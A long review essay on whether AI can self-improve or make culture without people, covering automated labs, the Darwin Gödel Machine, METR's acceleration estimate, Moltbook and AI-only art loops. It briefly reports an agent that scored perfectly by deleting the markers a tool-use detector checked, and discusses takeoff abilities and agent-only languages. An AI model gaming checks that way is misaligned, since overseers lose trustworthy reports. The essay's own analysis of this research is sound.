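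GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes for making protein, software checked that the laboratory could run them, and robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each recipe made. The model then used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, about 40% less than the previous best published result of $698.

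The results came from real chemistry, so they gave GPT-5 information that it couldn't have worked out from its training text. The project also shows how a laboratory can save time by testing thousands of recipes in each round. But people chose the protein and the goal, built the laboratory, handled the reagents and improved the experimental procedure. In later rounds, GPT-5 could also use the internet and read relevant papers. The project tested one protein in one type of system, so the recipe may not work as well for other proteins or systems.

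Cost per gram is also unusually easy to judge compared with, for example, whether a material is new. In 2023 researchers reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new materials from 58 attempts in 17 days. Its software identified the products largely from their X-ray scattering patterns. Outside chemists reanalysed those patterns and concluded that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials, partly because the software had misidentified slightly disordered versions of known compounds as new ones. The robots' measurements were real, but it took chemists who knew the older compounds to notice that the software had misinterpreted them.

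## AI research: how much agents do without people

Recursive self-improvement requires progress in AI research, but not in chemistry or medicine. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, and a program can score some of the work, such as making a model train faster. For the rest, somebody has to judge whether an idea deserves more effort and whether the results support the conclusion.

### A program that rewrites itself

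In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the rewrite would help. Nobody knows how to prove this for most useful changes to a modern AI system. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests its changes instead of proving that they will help.

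It works on coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which gives the model instructions, lets it read and edit files, and decides what to do with its answers. The system changes this program but never the model. It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants.
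2. A language model looks at a task that this agent failed and suggests a change, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The agent makes the change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If the results show that it still works, it joins the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

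The archive helps because a change that lowers an agent's score can still lead to improvements later. When the researchers kept only the latest agent, they saw much less progress. Progress also slowed when the first agent always did the rewriting. This slowdown is some evidence of recursion, because it suggests that agents that had already changed were better at making the next change.

This was a closed loop because no person approved each change, but people had already supplied the language model and the coding tasks and written the rule for picking parents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that benchmark scores determine which agents survive and that parts of the search process never change. The designers also assumed that an agent that is better at coding tasks will be better at improving itself. That is reasonable for small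 changes, since rewriting an agent is a coding task. It is less obvious for larger ones, because fixing a reported bug is quite different from working out how to design an agent.

The loop also depended on how well its score measured the goal. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the detector looked for.

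### Research questions without a score

Most research questions don't come with tests the way coding tasks do, so some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences and workshops for review. In 2025, Sakana AI entered three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 in a workshop's blind review, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

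Kirgis and colleagues propose "shadow evaluations" instead. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team tried this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data don't match the assumptions of TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data.

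Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question and could delegate tasks to subagents. For each run it had six days, $3,000 of API credit for model use, separate credit for GPUs, and access to the open web and several AI reviewing tools. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top AI conference. People intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable draft.

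The authors rejected both papers. The persona paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The best individual mark was 3 out of 4, for the persona paper's originality, but one of that paper's graders called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the TabPFN paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The grader called this a "proof by example".

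The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' opening hypotheses also resembled the researchers' early ideas. One small finding might be useful. Training a model on the tone of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make it behave badly more generally.

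The trouble began when the opening ideas failed. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring problems:

- The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. They rejected promising ideas after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and then presented these weak negative results as findings.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments.
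- They did not start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent gave up six approaches within 14 hours, and although it had more than 100 hours left, it never went back to look for another.
- They managed time and money badly. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

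The problem was the agents' poor judgement, not cheating. The team read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better verdict. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. An automatic check for false statements would therefore not have improved their papers much.

The results from the AI reviewers are more encouraging for self-improvement without people. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, and both papers were in fact bad. But a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times. An outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. A useful next test would mix the agents' papers with good ones to see whether the reviewers could pick out the good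 ones. If they could, developers could train agents on their verdicts, which would make open-ended research more like a verifiable task.

The project also included a small attempt at self-improvement. After two pilot runs, the team gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the software around the agent, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. But here a single trial took days and produced a paper instead of a score. Fable 5 read too much into one run and changed rules throughout the software without fixing the basic problems.

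### How far the result reaches

To check whether the model or its software had caused the earlier problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding tool, Codex. Most of the problems recurred. This agent found a real dataset with shifted data, whereas the earlier runs had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper again reported a negative result and made no new contribution.

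This makes a fault in one company's model or software a less likely explanation, but two research questions are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper and could not simply report that they had failed, which may have encouraged weak conclusions. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. They have published the reviews, and the logs and paper from one of the two projects, so others can check their interpretation.

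The agents had only six days and far less GPU time than the original authors, who also took much longer. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this explains the failures, because the agents didn't use all they had and the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments. More reasoning did help. The pilot runs used Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, and their writing and literature reviews were so much worse that the team didn't send those papers to the original authors.

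Developers have since released stronger models than the two in these experiments. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They planned a larger follow-up with newer models and better software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which makes a follow-up more necessary.

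The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on AI safety did far better than those in the shadow evaluations, but they had a score that showed whether each idea had worked. In the shadow evaluations, agents received a question and had to decide what would answer it. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the score may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits the wider pattern that loops do best where the evaluator is most reliable.

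### Twice as fast, with people

Agents that fail when working alone can still speed up the people they work for. The best evidence of how much they do so comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they also held about fifteen interviews, and that METR accepted free use of the models but no payment from Anthropic.

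The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is also that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

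The result depends on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

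METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at around 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

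Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarized METR's conclusion as AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI similarly said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that its 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

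Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

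A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company can both be true. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. Employees may also have exaggerated, and the polls don't show how much each explanation contributes.

METR's main estimate could be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate progress on others, and because Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks is now speeding up progress further. METR found no data shortage and saw no major limit on algorithms or computing power for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

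Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. These reasons are plausible, but they also suit Anthropic. On 5 November, McCandlish said the company planned to publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

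A company's research could reach a dangerous pace while people are still involved in it. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

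### Whether the improver improves

A system can get better for years without getting better at improving itself. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined how well researchers distinguish these two kinds of progress. In October 2026, they searched for studies of self-improving systems and analysed the full text of 114. In 90 of these, the researchers describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement.

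The most basic claim is that the final system is better than the first. To test this fairly, researchers need tasks that were not used to choose the changes. Suppose a loop produces 100 agents, each with a 40% chance of solving any given task, and tests every agent on 200 tasks. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of the hundred will typically score around 49%. Reporting that score would suggest a nine-point improvement even though all the agents are equally good.

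Testing on new tasks would reveal the mistake, because the winning agent would fall back to about 40% on average. By a broad definition, 90% of the 90 studies tested the final system on something beyond the development tasks, but only 60% clearly used tasks that had played no part in selection. In one set of experiments that the audit describes, the share of false promotions reached 20.7% under existing methods and fell to zero under a stricter one.

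An evaluator can also make the same error repeatedly. The audit describes a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task the changes were meant to help with. Scoring more tasks with the same judge would not reveal this kind of error, because the judge would repeat it.

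To show that the loop works reliably, researchers have to repeat all of it, because one run may have succeeded through a lucky early change. Only 22% of the 90 studies independently checked the results of two or more reruns. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the figures were lower, with 14% checking reruns and 45% using tasks that had played no part in selection. Skipping reruns is understandable given the time they can take. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

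The claim that matters most for an intelligence explosion is that the system has become better at making improvements. Suppose the original version of a loop raises an agent's score from 20% to 30%, and a later version raises another agent's from 50% to 55%. The later version made a smaller gain, but it may have had a harder task. To compare them, researchers would have to give both versions the same starting agent and the same budget, then test the agents they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test.

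Of the 26 studies that claimed a better way of making improvements, 23 reported some related comparison, and the results usually favored the new system. Only four compared an earlier and a later version from the same starting point with equal budgets. The other comparisons are still informative. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper, for example, compared a run where the part that does the rewriting could change with one where it stayed fixed. This tests whether allowing such changes helps over a whole run, but it doesn't separately measure how good the later rewriter is.

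Comparisons between a self-improving loop and the original system should give both the same computing power, because a loop uses a lot of it. Somebody could use the same amount to ask the original system for thousands of answers and keep the best. If that worked just as well, the gain would come from more searching, and the recursion would have added nothing.

Even a successful swap test would show only that a later version is better at improving things than an earlier one. An explosion requires those gains to keep growing, so researchers would have to repeat the test over many rounds and count all the resources used. Some untested systems may well pass. But published work so far gives much better evidence that closed loops can produce good systems than that the loops get better at producing them.

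### What happens when the people leave

METR's study has a similar gap. It compares Anthropic in 2024 with Anthropic in 2026, when its researchers had much stronger models, but in both years the researchers chose what to work on and judged the results. The comparison can show that better models made the company faster, but not how fast the models would be without the researchers.

Knowing that AI has doubled the rate of progress doesn't tell us how much progress it would make without people. Suppose research depends on judgement, J, and engineering, E, and both start at 1. If progress is J × E, an AI that doubles the engineering doubles progress. If progress is J + E, the AI has to triple the engineering to double progress, from 2 to 4. The doubling alone doesn't show which formula is right. If the people then leave and the AI has no judgement of its own, J falls to 0. Progress falls to zero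 under the first formula, but only from 4 to 3 under the second, which is still one and a half times the rate before AI.

Real agents have some judgement, so they fall somewhere between these cases. The shadow evaluations suggest that judgement and engineering multiply in open-ended research, because the agents ran hundreds of competent experiments and still made almost no progress on the questions. This fits the case for co-improvement, in which people and AIs do research together. But much of the work at a leading laboratory may be raising known scores, which requires less judgement from agents. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, and this may be the most important unknown in the dispute.

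Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from this data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

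The rise is remarkable, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may share the blind spots of the model it rates. The company also presumably starts by handing over the work that Claude does best, so the rest may be harder to automate. And an agent can lead a project without succeeding at it. In the shadow evaluations, the agents led nearly all of the work once they had the question, so they would have scored close to 100% on a similar measure, but the graders rejected both papers.

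## Culture: what AI makes without an audience

An AI can learn from a proof checker whether a proof is valid and from an experiment whether a recipe works, but it seems to need listeners to learn whether a song is good. Culture is the strongest case for the vacuum objection because people's enjoyment seems to be what makes cultural work good.

### Does art need an audience?

An isolated AI might lose track of which batteries people wanted, but the batteries it designed would still store energy. A joke that nobody could ever find funny would have no comparable use. What people find funny also depends on what they have heard before and what is happening in their lives, so an AI that couldn't watch anyone react would have to rely on an old record of their tastes. It could repeat what people used to like or try new things without finding out whether they worked. We can call this the audience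 argument.

Some philosophers go further and make an audience part of what art is. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an exhibition in New York under the title *Fountain*. It looked like any other urinal of that model, so its shape can't explain why it became famous. In the 1970s George Dickie proposed that an object becomes art when somebody acting on behalf of the art world offers it for appreciation. On that theory, an AI with no connection to the art world could design a urinal but couldn't make it a work of art, as Duchamp did.

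The rival view is that some standards of form or skill hold for very different audiences. David Hume observed in 1757 that Homer, who had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, still pleased Paris and London. Samuel Mehr and colleagues played short clips of songs from 86 small societies to listeners in 60 countries. The listeners could often tell dance songs from lullabies, despite knowing nothing about the singers. But Homer's readers and Mehr's listeners were all human, so these examples can't show whether a standard would hold for a nonhuman mind.

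The physicist David Deutsch argues that beauty is partly objective, because flowers evolved to attract insects and yet people find them beautiful too. The argument is ingenious, but it depends on which flowers are chosen. The titan arum attracts beetles and flies by smelling of rotting flesh, a smell very few people like.

A model trained on human culture doesn't need an objective standard to please people, because it has absorbed many of their tastes. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that ordinary readers could not reliably distinguish AI poems from poems by famous authors, and rated the AI poems higher on average. But readers rated a poem lower when they believed an AI had written it, so they also care who wrote it. It is harder to predict what happens to these inherited tastes when AI systems work mostly from one another's output.

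### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) tested this with a setup like the game of telephone. An image model, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a short text. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the image model drew a new picture from the description. Each run repeated this 100 times without human input.

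The researchers chose 100 starting texts to be as different from each other as possible. They ran each one at seven "temperatures", settings that control how random the wording of the descriptions is, for a total of 700 runs. One run started with a prime minister studying strategy documents. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then the library's architecture, and finally a luxurious red room.

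The other runs also lost their subjects. The researchers grouped the final descriptions into about 12 recurring motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms and cities at night, and called the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made each step more variable, but the runs still ended with much the same kinds of image. The researchers also tried all 16 combinations of four image models and four describing models, with 40 runs each, and the final images again formed clusters of similar pictures.

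The number 12 is approximate because it depends on the grouping method, and separate analyses of each temperature gave somewhat higher numbers. The loss of variety is much harder to dispute. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 steps, the pictures became consistent after about 100 steps but sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred steps later.

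A simple calculation shows how both could happen. Suppose an unusual picture has a 5% chance at each step of turning into a generic one, and a generic picture has a 0.2% chance of turning back. After 100 steps, 99.4% of runs will have reached a generic picture at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Each time a run turns generic, it stays that way for 500 steps on average. In the long run, runs spend about 96% of their time on generic pictures, wherever they began.

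Model collapse can't be the cause, because nobody retrained the models. Hintze instead suspects their original training data, which overrepresents the things people like to photograph. The loop also had no way to do better, because neither model was told to be inventive across steps, and nothing compared a picture with earlier ones or kept the more interesting of two. Similar drift happens with people. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported that when people passed stories and drawings from one to the next, the content gradually changed to fit what they already knew. The AI experiment is therefore good evidence about copying without selection, but weaker evidence about a group of AIs that could criticize each other's work.

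### Different models, similar ideas

A group of AIs could also use several models, in the hope of getting different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give reasons to doubt that this would help much. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They then used another program to turn every answer into a list of numbers and measured how similar two answers were, with 1 meaning that their lists point in the same direction.

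In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

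Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores need a better comparison. Answers to different requests score only about 0.1, but they have no topic in common. The critics instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' test of a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of all pairs of answers scored that high. So some of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question, but a substantial gap remains.

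The critics also point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that do have a human comparison. One found that models' answers were far more alike than people's. In the other, 94% of AI-assisted toy ideas overlapped, compared with none of those from people working without AI.

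Newer models still gave similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 of them for metaphors on 12 topics, and answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, although the requests differed from the original ones. Of the metaphors for time, 80.5% used a river.

Asking for variety helped a little. To count ideas, the critics used an "effective number",

N = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*),

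where *p* is the share of answers with each idea. Four equally common ideas give N = 4, while three ideas with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give only about 1.9. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the wording became much more varied, and the commonest idea's share of the answers that they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But N rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more answers became impossible to classify.

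An isolated AI might try to make up for this by producing many works and using another model to pick the best. Jiang and colleagues' results are discouraging here too. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and people often disagreed. Automatic judges' scores matched the average human rating less closely for these disputed answers, and for answers of similar quality. Some of that decline is statistical, because any judge will find it harder to rank answers that people rate almost equally. But an artist has to make such close choices once the obviously bad drafts are gone.

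### A social network for machines

The largest attempt at a culture among AIs has been Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, and Meta confirmed in March that it had bought the site. Within days of the opening, agents seemed to have founded a religion about crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and begun work on a private language.

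People configured the agents and could tell them what to post, so the agents were not isolated. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use timing to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people prompted. Agents normally wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while an owner who steps in will disturb the pattern. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average time between posts. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests they ran on their own, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human involvement.

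Li examined six of Moltbook's viral phenomena and found that none clearly began with an agent acting alone. Timing is an imperfect guide to human involvement, because a technical fault can make an agent post irregularly, and an agent that posts on schedule may be preaching a religion its owner wrote into its instructions. Still, Moltbook's most famous moments are poor evidence of a culture that arose without people.

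Researchers disagree about whether the agents developed shared norms. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring kinds of post in 189 of the site's communities, and an AI judge identified at least one clear norm in 130. When automated posts about a trading token flooded the site, agents complained, even in communities that the posts hadn't reached. But human forums, which models are trained on, contain many complaints about spam, so the agents may have learned this norm in training.

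There is less evidence that the agents learned from each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents hardly adapted to the ones they talked to, and that no lasting leaders or shared memory emerged on the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91.4% of agents who started a discussion never returned to it, and that nearly two-thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post. The agents responded quickly when the site changed the checklist it gave them, but mostly ignored its general advice, such as to upvote good posts.

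*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the same statistical patterns as on human forums, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. But very simple processes can produce these patterns, so finding them doesn't show that the agents had a culture in any richer sense.

Lai and colleagues have the best evidence on whether novelty lasts. They collected 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months and followed about 30,000 regularly active agents. Each agent's output tended to become less varied over time, and the agents became slightly more alike. Li, Li and Zhou had not found this narrowing, but they studied only the first few weeks and looked at the site as a whole, where a steady average can hide changes in individual agents.

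A minority of agents stayed both varied and distinctive. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 more to find out why. The owners of the most novel agents cared more about novelty, gave their agents unusual material, often from their own lives, and changed that material when the agents began to repeat themselves. Owners who merely intervened more often did not get better results. This fits the audience argument well, because the owners of the most novel agents acted as an audience that got bored with repetition. But the researchers did not assign owners to agents at random, so people who care about novelty may also differ in other ways, such as how much they spend on better models.

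Experiments give some support to the same conclusion. Lai and colleagues describe an experiment with 879 people. AI-only networks started out creative but lost variety over time, while mixed networks of people and AIs kept the most variety. But the design of an AI society also matters. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world made things that became more complex, on average, when other agents could reuse and extend them, which resembles cumulative culture. An AI judged how novel the creations were, so it is unclear whether people would have found them interesting.

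### What players learned from machines

The best evidence against the audience argument comes from games. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it learned everything beyond the rules without an audience. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether people could learn any of what it had learned.

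Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas. They kept ideas that seemed absent from human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

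Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded ideas that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But it shows that an idea developed without human examples or an audience can still be valuable to human experts.

A much larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023), looked outside the laboratory, at more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. To judge each move, the researchers used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chances of winning after that move with the chances after the program's own choice. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per move. They also recorded which moves were new, meaning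 previously unobserved.

After superhuman Go programs appeared, professional players made significantly better decisions. They also played new moves more often, and those moves became associated with better play. One example is invading the corner early at the 3-3 point. Teachers had long warned against this, but it became common once strong programs played it.

The programs probably caused much of the change, given its timing, though players also had better training tools and more games to study. Players probably copied some of the new moves from the programs rather than inventing them. AlphaGo, the first of these programs, had started from human games, but later ones that professionals used for training, such as Leela Zero, had learned by self-play. Go players too were therefore studying knowledge that machines had developed without human examples.

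These studies show that work made without an audience can matter to one later, but the finding doesn't carry over easily to poetry. A Go player has a reason to study a strange move before understanding it, because the program that played it keeps winning. No similar evidence shows that an equally strange poem is worth studying, so a reader may reasonably give up after a few lines. People also invented chess and Go and decided what counts as winning, so the programs were working on a problem that people had set. An AI that invented its own game, mastered it and then showed us the results would be a much harder test.

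### A culture that only AIs care about

Perhaps no person would ever care about that game, but other AIs would. The early days of Moltbook give a small hint of what such a culture might look like. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites a post about Moltspeak, "a language designed by six agents who argued about whether it should exist". The post's title alone doesn't show whether any agents used the language, or how much their owners were involved. But a shorthand that let agents exchange ideas faster would be useful to them even if no person could read it.

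Such a culture could have value even if outsiders couldn't appreciate it. Nobody today can read rongorongo, the signs that people on Easter Island carved into wooden tablets, but we don't conclude that the signs meant nothing to the carvers. Even if culture needs an audience to have value, it doesn't follow that the audience must be human.

The comparison assumes, however, that AIs can care about things as the islanders did. If they can enjoy a story or be bored by one, then a tradition of better and better stories would be progress for them, whatever people thought of it. But it is hard to see who would benefit from better stories if AIs only process and produce text and none of it matters to them. Researchers and philosophers disagree about which description fits today's systems and how to find out which will fit future ones.

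We could still test whether an AI culture was developing or merely changing. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, an AI can be the observer who judges whether work is novel and learnable. Researchers could train models on different amounts of an AI society's early work and measure how well each predicted the later work. If the later work was both novel and learnable, the society would be building on its past. Moltbook would probably do badly on this test, since its agents rarely returned to a conversation and their output narrowed over time.

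An AI society that passed the test would have produced new work, and that work would be relevant to AIs if it helped them do things or if they could care about it. Whether people should also count this work as progress depends on what they wanted from AI. Someone who hoped for new novels and music would have gained nothing unless a translator could make some of the work enjoyable to people, as the chess researchers did with AlphaZero's ideas.

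## What the objection means for a fast takeoff

The vacuum objection could be sound and still leave a fast takeoff possible. Stories that only AIs could enjoy might disappoint people, but they wouldn't slow down an AI that was trying to become more capable. Even if an isolated AI's progress would eventually stop or drift, a fast takeoff needs that progress to last only months, and much of it could be progress that no person wants. To rule out a fast takeoff, the objection would have to show that the AI's own abilities would stop improving before the takeoff could happen.

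### Progress that only the machine needs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that an intelligence explosion requires much less, since the only domains that matter are those that help a system make itself more intelligent. Bostrom lists six abilities that would speed up a takeoff: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system could excel at all of them without producing a theorem or a song that anyone admired. Social manipulation and economic productivity depend on knowing what people want, and that knowledge could go out of date if the system were isolated. The other four abilities depend on it much less.

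The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes a similar point by comparing AI research with mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand more, so inventing group theory mattered far more than settling any one conjecture. AI companies, by contrast, want a recipe that makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they don't much care why it works. Thurston's complaint about theorems that nobody understands has no real equivalent in AI research, because a training trick that works improves the next model even if nobody understands it.

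This is the best reply to the vacuum objection as an argument against a takeoff. It mostly removes the demand that people find the results interesting. It does less to answer the argument from information, and Benthall himself thinks that argument is enough to make an explosion very unlikely. Becoming more intelligent partly means becoming better at prediction, and he lists four ways to do that:

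- **Calculate more accurately.** Nothing can improve on a perfect calculation.
- **Calculate faster.** The hardware sets a limit.
- **Start from better assumptions.** By definition, these are whatever the system hasn't learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose better ones.
- **Get more informative data.** This requires contact with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't undergo an intelligence explosion just by changing its own software, and would first need faster hardware and better data. These limits are real, but he doesn't estimate how far below them existing systems are. With the same data and chips, a model that learned as efficiently as a person would be far more capable than today's models.

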